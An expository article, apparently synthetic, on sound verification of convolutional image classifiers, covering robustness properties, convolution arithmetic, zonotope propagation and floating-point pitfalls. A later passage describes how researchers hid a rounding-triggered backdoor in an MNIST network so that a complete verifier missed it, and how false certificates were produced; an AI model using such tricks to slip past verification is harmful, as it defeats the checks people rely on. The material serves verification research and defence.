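# Sound verification of convolutional neural networks: network reduction and set propagation on convolution layers

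## Convolution layers, robustness proofs and sound bounds

A convolutional neural network, used mostly for images, has layers that slide a small grid of weights across their input and compute a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) traces these networks back to character recognition in the 1990s, and their present popularity to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the previous best results in the ImageNet image classification challenge. As with other neural networks, a change to the input that a person would barely notice can change the predicted class. Formal verification attempts to prove that this cannot happen for any input in a precisely described set, for a given network.

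### The verification question

Correctness is hard to define for an image classifier. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network. Robustness is easier to define because it only compares the network's output on one image with its outputs on nearby images.

The question has three ingredients: an input set $\mathcal{X}$, a network $\Phi$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of unsafe outputs. Write $\Phi(\mathcal{X})$ for all the outputs that the network produces on inputs from $\mathcal{X}$. In the form that Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use, the verifier has to show that

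$$\Phi(\mathcal{X}) \cap \mathcal{S} = \emptyset .$$

For robustness, the input set comes from an image $x^0$ and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to each pixel:

$$\mathcal{X} = \{\, x : |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i \,\}.$$

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If the correct class is the third, for example, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every output in which another score equals or exceeds the third. Ladner and Althoff often use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

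Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, specify the safe outputs instead of the unsafe ones and let the user measure the change in other ways, such as by the sum of the changes over all pixels. The formula above concerns only the surroundings of a single image, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't guarantee the result for another photograph of the same sign. Bollig uses the sum over all pixels and requires the predicted class to stay the same around every image in a whole region.

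Testing cannot replace the proof. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Testing every combination of just the lowest and highest permitted values would take $2^{3072}$ runs of the network, a 925-digit number, and would still miss all the values in between.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a property. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a real violation. Soundness is essential because an unsound verifier's "holds" is not a proof. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how often it returns "holds" for properties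 that do hold, and on how long it takes.

Most sound but incomplete methods compute an outer-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce and possibly others. If this set does not intersect $\mathcal{S}$, neither does the true output set, which completes the proof. If it does intersect $\mathcal{S}$, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds its rival's by between 0.1 and 0.5 on all inputs in $\mathcal{X}$, but the computed bounds put the difference between −0.1 and 0.7. The network is robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Liu and colleagues note that a solver using such bounds may even report a violation here, so a "violated" result from an incomplete method is somewhat doubtful until a concrete image confirms it.

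Like some other papers, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) describes verification as a search for a counterexample, an input that meets the input conditions and leads to an undesired output. Readers comparing papers need to remember that "satisfiable" here means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the network behaves as desired.

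### Why exact answers cost so much

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its graph consists of two straight pieces. If we know which piece applies for every ReLU in the network, only linear equations and inequalities remain. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. However, $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of pieces, and an exact method may have to check a great many of them.

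Could some cleverer method avoid the search? Probably not in general. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every instance in polynomial time would do the same for a large family of problems for which nobody has ever found one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with a single hidden layer, by translating a logic puzzle known as 3SAT into a network. The puzzle gives $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, each with three entries; an entry is a variable or its negation, and every clause needs at least one true entry. Sälzer and Lange give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and one output:

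$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_i - \tfrac12 \right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_j - b_j - c_j).$$

Here $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ are the three entries of clause $j$, with $x_i$ for a variable and $1 - x_i$ for its negation, and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. Each term of the first sum is at most ½, and equals ½ only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and for inputs of 0 and 1 it is zero only if every clause has a true entry. So the output can reach $n/2$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a verifier that decides whether $n/2$ is reachable also decides whether the puzzle is solvable.

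Katz and colleagues had claimed the hardness result earlier. The result holds, but their proof had an error that has since been repaired. The original proof relied on a small subnetwork meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange show that this subnetwork accepts every input between 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange's network contains no convolution layer, and a hard problem can have easy special cases. Convolutions offer no escape, though. Put a convolution layer with a single weight of 1 in front of the network above: it copies the inputs, which are never negative and so pass a ReLU unchanged, and the result is a convolutional network that is just as hard to verify. (Whether networks that consist of convolutions alone are easier is another matter, and this argument does not touch it.)

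NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. Bollig proves that an algorithm can in principle always decide the problem for ReLU networks. But the networks that people want to verify have thousands of ReLUs or more, which is why so much of the work gives up completeness for sound bounds that are quick to compute.

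### What a convolution layer computes

The small grid of weights is called the kernel, or filter. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter produces one grid of outputs, called a channel, so a layer with 16 filters has 16 output channels. The input can have channels too, such as the red, green and blue of a colour image, in which case a filter has a separate grid of weights for each channel. The stride is the number of steps the filter moves from one position to the next. Padding is a border of zeros around the input.

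Let the input $I$ have $c$ channels, let $K$ hold the weights of all filters, each of height $h_K$ and width $w_K$, and let $s$ be the stride and $p$ the padding on each side. Counting every index from 1, output channel $k$ has at row $i$ and column $j$ the value

$$O_{k,i,j} = b_k + \sum_{l=1}^{c} \sum_{m=1}^{h_K} \sum_{n=1}^{w_K} K_{k,l,m,n}\; \bar I_{\,l,\;(i-1)s+m-p,\;(j-1)s+n-p}\,,$$

where $\bar I$ equals $I$ inside the image and 0 outside it. An activation function such as ReLU usually follows.

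Two of the papers on verifying these networks print the formula with slips that matter to anyone implementing it. Ladner and Althoff, who leave out stride, padding and bias, write the position as $i+m$ and $j+n$ while counting from 1. Read literally, this skips the first row and column of the image, and the last output would need a row that does not exist. The position should be $i+m-1$ and $j+n-1$. The plain sum is right when indices start at 0, as in the version by Ostrovsky and colleagues. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, have the correct positions but place the bias inside the triple sum, so a 3 × 3 filter over three channels would add it 27 times. Their conversion of the layer into an unrolled matrix, the large sparse matrix that applies the same convolution to a flattened image, adds it once.

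For the size of the output, Dumoulin and Visin give the rule for an input of length $i$ and a kernel of length $k$, along each axis separately:

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. A row of six pixels under a kernel of length three gives four outputs. A stride of two would give two outputs, and a padding of one with the original stride would give six. Zhang and Xu have $p$ in place of $2p$, although their matrix pads both sides. Padding exists because unpadded layers shrink the image. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, ten layers of 5 × 5 filters reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, removing about 30% of the pixels, all of them at the edges.

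In signal processing, "convolution" means reversing the kernel before sliding it, and the operation without the reversal is called cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin follow the machine-learning habit of calling the unreversed operation convolution, on the ground that the two are interchangeable when training chooses the weights. The difference matters when someone writes the kernel by hand. For example, reversing the kernel (1, 0, −1) gives (−1, 0, 1), which changes the sign of every output.

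In a fully connected layer, each output has its own weight for each input. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) presents a convolution layer as such a layer with many weights set to zero and the remaining ones tied together. Because of the zeros, each output depends only on a small local patch of the input, called its receptive field. The tying is called weight sharing and means that the layer uses the same filter weights at every position.

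Convolution layers always have both local windows and shared weights, but a layer can have local windows without sharing weights. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes locally connected layers, which keep the small windows but give every position its own weights, so that a network can treat the middle of an image differently from its edge. On a CIFAR-10 image, one output channel with a 3 × 3 filter and no padding has 900 outputs. A fully connected layer would need about 2.8 million weights to compute them. Local windows reduce this to 24,300, and sharing the weights reduces it further to 27.

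A local window limits which pixels can affect a neuron, and therefore how many terms go into a verifier's bound on it. Weight sharing makes the layer compact to store but does not reduce the set of pixels on which a neuron depends. Merging neurons, which means replacing several of them with one, disrupts weight sharing more easily than it disrupts locality.

### Intervals, zonotopes and generators

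To bound the outputs, a verifier must represent a set of images in a form it can propagate through the layers. The simplest form is a box, which gives each pixel an interval $[l, u]$ of all numbers from $l$ to $u$. For example, a pixel of 0.8 with a perturbation radius of 0.1 has the interval [0.7, 0.9]. The set $\mathcal{X}$ defined above is a box.

Boxes have no memory of how values hang together. A zonotope does better. It consists of a centre $c$ and some directions of variation $g_1, \dots, g_q$, the generators, each with its own factor between −1 and 1:

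$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, g_j \;:\; -1 \le \beta_j \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

The generator (0.1, 0.1), for example, brightens or darkens two pixels by the same amount, up to 0.1. With the centre (0.8, 0.8) and this one generator, the zonotope is the line segment from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.9). The two generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) would let the pixels vary independently, and the zonotope would be the full square [0.7, 0.9] × [0.7, 0.9].

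When a zonotope is converted back to a box, the interval in each coordinate extends to either side of the centre by the sum of the absolute values of the generators in that coordinate. For the segment, this gives [0.7, 0.9] for both pixels, the same box as for the square, so the information that the segment's two pixels are always equal is lost. Their difference is exactly 0, but the intervals only place it in [−0.2, 0.2]. Convolution kernels often compute such differences between nearby pixels.

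### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand will carry the examples from here on. Its input is a single row of six pixels,

$$x^0 = (0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2),$$

a bright area next to a dark one. Each pixel may change by up to 0.1, so the input set is a box, or equally a zonotope with centre $x^0$ and six generators, one for each pixel.

The first layer is a convolution with kernel (1, 0, −1), stride 1, no padding and no bias. It computes $y_i = x_i - x_{i+2}$ at four positions, so it responds to an edge between bright and dark. A ReLU turns $y_1, \dots, y_4$ into $r_1, \dots, r_4$. The second convolution has kernel (1, 1) and adds neighbouring values, $z_i = r_i + r_{i+1}$, giving three outputs.

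For the unperturbed image, $y$ is (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0). No entry is negative, so $r$ equals $y$, and $z$ is (0.6, 1.2, 0.6). The highest score is $z_2$, in the middle, where the edge is. The property to prove is that $z_1$ stays below $z_2$ for every permitted change of the pixels, so the unsafe set contains all outputs with $z_1 \ge z_2$.

The ranges of $y$ follow from the input intervals. The lowest value of $x_1 - x_3$ is the lowest $x_1$ minus the highest $x_3$, or 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the highest value is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The same method gives the other three ranges.

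| Neuron | Computes | Unperturbed value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $x_1 - x_3$ | 0 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| $y_2$ | $x_2 - x_4$ | 0.6 | [0.4, 0.8] |
| $y_3$ | $x_3 - x_5$ | 0.6 | [0.4, 0.8] |
| $y_4$ | $x_4 - x_6$ | 0 | [−0.2, 0.2] |

Each range is exact for its own neuron, since the two pixels the neuron depends on vary independently. But the box formed by the four ranges is an outer-approximation. For $y_1$ to reach 0.2, the third pixel has to drop to 0.7, and then $y_3$ can be at most 0.6. The box therefore contains the combination $y_1 = 0.2$ and $y_3 = 0.8$, which no permitted image produces.

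The ranges also show that two of the four ReLUs in the toy network have no effect, because $y_2$ and $y_3$ can never be negative. Ostrovsky and colleagues apply the same reasoning in a small example to a neuron with range [0.05, 1.2]. The neurons $y_1$ and $y_4$ are unstable ReLUs, because their ranges contain both negative and positive values and so do not determine which straight piece applies. An exact verifier that started from these bounds would have at most four combinations of pieces to try, instead of sixteen.

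## Whether a convolution is just another linear layer

In real arithmetic, a convolution is a linear map, so anyone with a verifier for fully connected networks can start using it on convolutional ones. Convolutions may still need separate treatment, because a convolution layer and a fully connected layer that compute the same function can differ in the memory they need, in how uncertain weights affect them, and in the numbers a computer produces.

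### The filter as a matrix

Stack the six pixels of the toy network in a column vector $x$. The first layer then computes

$$y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} x .$$

In the layer's unrolled matrix, each row holds the kernel (1, 0, −1), one step further to the right than in the row above. Only eight of the matrix's 24 entries are nonzero. Multiplying the matrix by the unperturbed image gives (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0), the same as before.

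For images with several channels, padding and a stride, Zhang and Xu build the matrix as a product of two, $\tilde W = \tilde W^{\text{conv}}\, \tilde W^{p}$. They first flatten the image into one long vector, channel by channel and row by row. The padding matrix $\tilde W^{p}$ copies each pixel to its place in the padded image. It contains only zeros and ones, and its rows for the border are entirely zero. The convolution matrix $\tilde W^{\text{conv}}$ then applies the filters. Let the padded image have height $h_P$ and width $w_P$, and each output channel height $h_O$ and width $w_O$. For output position $(i,j)$, the weight $K_{k,l,m,n}$ goes into

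$$\begin{aligned} \text{row} \quad & (k-1)\,h_O w_O + (i-1)\,w_O + j, \\ \text{column} \quad & (l-1)\,h_P w_P + \big((i-1)s + m - 1\big)\,w_P + (j-1)s + n . \end{aligned}$$

A weight's row number identifies the output value it contributes to, and its column number identifies the padded pixel it multiplies. The bias vector contains $b_k$ once for every position in channel $k$.

With a padding of one, the toy network's first layer would have six outputs. The padding matrix is then 8 × 6, the convolution matrix is 6 × 8, and their product is

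$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and last rows have each lost a weight, because there the kernel hangs over the edge of the image.

Average pooling, which replaces each window by its mean, works the same way. With windows of two values and a stride of two, the matrix has rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), and it turns (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0) into (0.3, 0.3). Zhang and Xu divide by the full window size even where the window covers padding, so a network that averages only over real pixels needs larger matrix entries for windows that overlap the padding.

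They add that batch normalisation converts "in a similar manner". This layer rescales and shifts each channel, and the scale $a_k$ and shift $t_k$ are fixed after training. We can therefore fold them into the preceding convolution by multiplying the weights of filter $k$ by $a_k$ and replacing its bias $b_k$ with $a_k b_k + t_k$. A scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1 would turn the toy kernel into (2, 0, −2) with a bias of 0.1. Max pooling is not linear, so no single matrix can replace it.

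The second premise is also right. A solver needs just one linear equation for each output of a linear layer, and a zonotope stays a zonotope under a linear map. Zhang and Xu prove that their method is sound for fully connected ReLU networks, meaning that it encloses every output. The proof extends to convolutional networks in one step, because the unrolled network has exactly the same outputs.

### What the matrix costs

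A convolution layer with 32 filters of size 3 × 3 takes as input a 32 × 32 colour image, padded by one pixel on each side. Each filter has 27 weights and a bias, so the layer has 896 parameters. It produces 32,768 output values from 3,072 input values, so the unrolled matrix has 32,768 × 3,072 entries, about 100.7 million.

Nearly all of them are zero. Along one axis, three weights at 32 positions make 96 pairs of a weight and a pixel. Two of these pairs fall on the padding, which leaves 94. Each filter therefore contributes at most 94² = 8,836 nonzero entries per input channel, and the 32 filters over three channels contribute 848,256, or 0.84% of the matrix. Larger images make the proportion far worse:

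| Image | Parameters | Matrix entries | Nonzero entries | Full matrix at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 896 | 101 million | 0.85 million | 0.4 GB |
| 64 × 64 | 896 | 1.6 billion | 3.5 million | 6.4 GB |
| 224 × 224 | 896 | 242 billion | 43 million | 967 GB |

Zhang and Xu point to sparse storage as a remedy, which keeps only the nonzero entries and their positions. At four bytes for each value and four for its column number, the smallest matrix in the table shrinks to about 7 MB, and multiplying by it takes no more multiplications than sliding the filter does. But the matrix still repeats each weight up to 1,024 times, and 7 MB is almost two thousand times what the 896 parameters need. That is tolerable for one layer, but a tool that cannot use sparse matrices needs far more memory. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Xu verify has four convolution layers, with 32,768,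 8,192, 16,384 and 4,096 neurons, and their full matrices would have about 570 million entries.

Ostrovsky and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing tools typically verified convolutional networks by converting them to fully connected ones, and that this was costly because larger networks take longer to verify. This needs some qualification. Unrolling adds no neurons, and a zero entry is not a connection, so an exact verifier has the same ReLUs to search through as before. The extra cost lies in memory and arithmetic, and it falls mainly on tools that store the zeros or multiply by them. (The sets that a verifier sends through the layers can take up far more memory than the weights, and unrolling does nothing about that.)

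In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) certifies robustness by bounding how fast a network's scores can change with its input. The bound comes from the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Murray tests only fully connected networks but expects the theory to cover zero-padded convolutions too, because they are linear operators. Applying it to them would still require sound upper bounds on their spectral norms.

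In Murray's experiments, computing the norms once for each network took 2.8 seconds with hidden layers of 128 neurons and 192 seconds with 1,024, roughly four times as long for each doubling. If that growth continued for five more doublings, to 32,768 neurons, the computation would take more than two days. This is a crude extrapolation, but it helps explain why Murray refers to methods designed specifically for the norms of convolution layers.

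### One uncertain weight, many copies

So far the weights have been exact numbers. Sometimes a verifier has only a range for each weight, for example because the hardware stores weights imprecisely. If a filter consists of a single weight $k$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and two neighbouring pixels both equal 1, then both outputs are $k$ and their difference is always 0. The unrolled matrix contains $k$ twice. If a verifier gives each copy its own interval [0.9, 1.1], one copy can be 0.9 while the other is 1.1, and the computed difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2.

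As in the earlier two-pixel example, the tied copies form a line segment and the independent copies fill a square.

For a larger filter, let weight $m$ vary by up to $\delta_m$ around its normal value. Let it multiply the input $u_m$ at one position and $v_m$ at another, and hold these inputs fixed. The difference between the two outputs can then move away from its normal value by at most

$$\sum_m \delta_m\, |u_m - v_m| \ \text{ with tied copies,} \qquad \sum_m \delta_m \big(|u_m| + |v_m|\big) \ \text{ with independent copies.}$$

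The first sum is small wherever two patches of the image look alike, which is common in photographs, while the second is small only where both patches are dark.

The looser bound can make a proof fail. In the toy network, if the second kernel is $(a, b)$ instead of (1, 1), with $a$ and $b$ each between 0.6 and 1.4, and the image is unperturbed, the outputs to compare are $z_1 = 0.6b$ and $z_2 = 0.6a + 0.6b$. With tied copies, $z_2 - z_1 = 0.6a$, which is at least 0.36, so the middle score stays higher. With independent copies, $b$ can be 0.6 in $z_2$ and 1.4 in $z_1$, so the lower bound on the difference becomes 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.84 = −0.12, and the proof fails. The proof works for any deviation below 1 when the copies are tied, but only for deviations below ⅓ when they are independent.

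Treating the copies of a weight as independent is still sound, because the independent combinations include every combination in which the copies are equal. It is also the right model for a chip on which each copy is a separate component with its own error. If a device stores the filter once and reuses it, the independent model includes networks that cannot occur.

A verifier can keep all copies of a weight equal by giving each weight one factor between −1 and 1 and using that factor at every position. The layer with 32 filters then needs 896 factors instead of several hundred thousand. With fixed inputs, a zonotope can represent the result exactly. When the pixels vary too, the outputs contain products of a weight's factor and a pixel's factor. A zonotope cannot represent these products exactly, so the verifier has to enclose them with an additional error term.

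Quantisation, which rounds weights to a coarser grid to save memory, does not create this problem by itself, because the rounded weights are known numbers and unrolling copies them exactly. Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the gap between a network and its quantised version over a region of inputs, assuming both run in real arithmetic. Merging neurons, by contrast, can break the tie between weights even when every weight is known, because it may change some rows of the matrix and leave others unchanged.

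### The same sum in a different order

Rounding can make a verifier declare a false property proved, whereas independent copies only prevent it from proving some true ones. Computers mostly work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, working from left to right gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 2020.

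Software libraries have several ways to compute a convolution. They can slide the filter, multiply by a matrix, or use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which replaces the sliding sum with a multiplication of frequencies. Another method, Winograd's, saves multiplications by computing neighbouring outputs together. For a kernel $(g_1, g_2, g_3)$ and inputs $d_1, \dots, d_4$ it forms four products:

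$$\begin{aligned} p_1 &= (d_1 - d_3)\,g_1, & p_2 &= (d_2 + d_3)\,\tfrac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3}{2}, \\ p_3 &= (d_3 - d_2)\,\tfrac{g_1 - g_2 + g_3}{2}, & p_4 &= (d_2 - d_4)\,g_3 . \end{aligned}$$

The two outputs are $p_1 + p_2 + p_3$ and $p_2 - p_3 - p_4$. Expanding them gives the usual sums, $d_1 g_1 + d_2 g_2 + d_3 g_3$ and $d_2 g_1 + d_3 g_2 + d_4 g_3$, which take six products to compute directly.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. The toy network's second kernel, with a zero added, is (1, 1, 0), and it is applied to two dark pixels and a bright one, with values 0.101, 0.102 and 0.955. The direct sum is 0.203, with no rounding. Winograd's method computes $p_1 = -0.854$ and $p_3 = 0$ exactly, but $p_2 = 1.057$ has four digits and is rounded to 1.06, so the output is 0.206. The bright pixel has weight zero and should not affect the output, but it causes the entire error because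 its contributions to $p_1$ and $p_2$ are only guaranteed to cancel in real arithmetic.

Actual number formats keep more digits, so each error is smaller, but the errors accumulate over many operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that Winograd and FFT convolutions give different outputs depending on the numerical optimisations used.

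### False proofs from rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether such small differences can invalidate a proof. They used two networks, each with two convolution layers and two fully connected layers. One classified CIFAR-10 images and the other classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They verified the networks with MIPVerify, which is complete in theory and uses a commercial optimisation program for the search. They then compared its results with those of five convolution routines available through PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

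They began with an image for which MIPVerify claimed robustness, and darkened it until the claim only just held. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the correct class closest to losing. Finally they added random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of that image, keeping those that reduced the correct class's lead, until the running network chose another class or the search gave up. They used 32 images from each dataset, and counted how often they found an image that contradicted the verifier:

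| Convolution routine | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| Default routine, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 false claims in 320 attempts, and Winograd's method accounts for 32 of them. The first routine in the table copies the kernel into a matrix and applies it to the flattened input. So unrolling the network for the verifier gives no protection even when the deployed program also unrolls it, because the verifier's solver uses its own precision and order of operations.

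Jia and Rinard chose the darkened images to lie at the boundary of what the verifier could prove, so the counts do not measure how often an ordinary proof is wrong. An incomplete verifier leaves some margin for error near that boundary. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds a network with linear functions. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about the latter.

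It no longer had this protection when Jia and Rinard could design the network themselves. They built a small one that starts with a 5 × 5 convolution. CROWN proved that one of the network's neurons could never become active, but all five routines activated it. Verifiers often combine consecutive layers into one matrix when the ReLUs between them are always active, but the combined matrix is equivalent to the separate layers only in real arithmetic.

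Zombori and colleagues went further and hid a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret input pattern switches on. The switch is a neuron that adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier's solver adds the 1 to the huge number first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. They built this switch into a convolutional MNIST network by adding filters, and set it to change every prediction whenever the top left pixel exceeded 0.05. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack within a radius of 0.1, the same as for the network without the backdoor, when the correct figure was 100%.

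Their defence changes every weight by a tiny random amount, such as one part in a billion, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. In about half of the altered networks the backdoor stops working. In one where it survived, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%. This defends against one trick. It does not certify a range of weights, because the verifier checks only one randomly altered network at a time.

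More recently, Murray examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has machine-checked code. On three ordinary, fully connected image classifiers, a search around the test images at the usual radii found no false certificates. Murray then added a constant of about a million to each neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false, as were 370 (7.9%) of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates.

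Rounding therefore seems to be a minor danger when an honest developer verifies an ordinary network with a wide margin, but a serious one when the network comes from someone who wants it to pass verification.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding error by leaving a margin, provided someone proves that the margin is large enough. Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that this margin covers the error, and a hostile designer can enlarge the error at will. Murray computes a bound on how far rounding can move the scores for any permitted input, and certifies an image only if the correct class's lead exceeds this bound plus the largest possible change in real arithmetic.

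In single precision, with about seven significant digits, the share of MNIST test images that are both correctly classified and certified falls from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if measurements made before deployment tighten the bound. Murray's certifier shows no such drop in double precision, so a user who can accept the slower format can avoid most of the difficulty.

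Other verifiers use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but the bounds may not cover the network's calculation if the network uses a different algorithm from the one they describe. In the three-digit example, the direct sum needs no rounding, so its interval is the single number 0.203, and Winograd's 0.206 lies outside it. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. They think outward rounding could be extended to Winograd's method, but had no evidence on how well it would work.

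Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem either, since the deployed network still rounds. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but if those assumptions include real arithmetic, the proof is about a different network from the one that runs. This is why the certifier with machine-checked code issued its false certificates. Murray's new theory includes floating-point rounding in its assumptions, and a proof assistant has checked it, but the experiments used a separate program that has no such proof. The theory also leaves hardware-specific routines to future work, which include many of the fast convolutions in use.

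One could instead verify the program itself, with every operation in its actual order. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%. Even a good tool would need a program that always performs its operations in the same order. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations within set tolerances, describes deployed systems whose results vary with the order of summation and the scheduling of tasks. Libraries with reproducible operations avoid this, but they run more slowly and take more engineering effort.

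Quantisation is a neater solution, because it can restore the equality between the filter and its matrix. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting all layer inputs to multiples of a step $s_0$ and all weights to multiples of a step $s_1$. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of $s_0 s_1$, provided any bias is too. If every implementation's error is at most $E$, and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ recovers the exact value, whichever algorithm produced it. The coarse steps restrict what the network can learn, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was relatively little research on training and verifying such networks.

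Most current tools do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Ostrovsky and colleagues use Marabou as their solver, and Zhang and Xu take their interval bounds from CROWN. Their guarantees therefore apply to the convolutional network as a mathematical function, and extending them to a running program requires a separate argument about its rounding errors.

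## Sending sets of images through a convolution

To send a set of images through a layer, a verifier needs a rule for each way of describing the set. For convolutions these rules are short because, in real arithmetic (assumed from here on), the layer is linear apart from its bias. The rules apply the filter directly, without building the unrolled matrix. They differ in how well they preserve the relations between neighbouring outputs, which often determines whether a proof succeeds.

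### Intervals: a centre and a radius

A box of images has a centre image $c$ and a radius image $r$, which holds the largest change allowed at each pixel. Write $K * c$ for sliding the filter $K$ over $c$ without adding a bias. The box of outputs then has

$$c' = K * c + b, \qquad r' = |K| * r,$$

where $|K|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A weight $k$ turns a change of up to $r$ in its pixel into a change of up to $|k|\,r$ in the output. The pixels under one window vary independently, so their worst changes can all happen together and the radii add up. In the toy network $|K|$ is (1, 0, 1) and every pixel has radius 0.1, so every output has radius 0.2, which gives the four ranges worked out earlier. Padding puts zeros into both images, because the border never changes.

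Convolving only the darkest and the brightest permitted images and taking the two results as bounds is unsound. In the toy network, both images give (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0), which would wrongly imply that the outputs cannot change. An output is smallest when the pixels under negative weights are as bright as possible and those under positive weights are as dark as possible. Splitting the kernel into its positive part (1, 0, 0) and its negative part (0, 0, −1) gives sound bounds, but requires four convolutions instead of two.

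How much a box widens depends on the sum of the filter's absolute weights. The weights of a filter that averages three pixels add up to 1, so the radius stays at 0.1. The absolute weights of the edge filter (1, 0, −1) add up to 2, so the radius doubles to 0.2.

### Generators as images

For a zonotope, the verifier stores each generator as an image of the same shape as the input. It convolves the centre with the bias and each generator without it:

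$$K * \Big(c + \sum_j \beta_j g_j\Big) + b \;=\; (K * c + b) + \sum_j \beta_j\,(K * g_j).$$

The left side is the layer's output for one image in the set, and the right side is the point of the new zonotope with the same factors. The new zonotope therefore contains the output for every image in the set and no other points, so the rule is exact.

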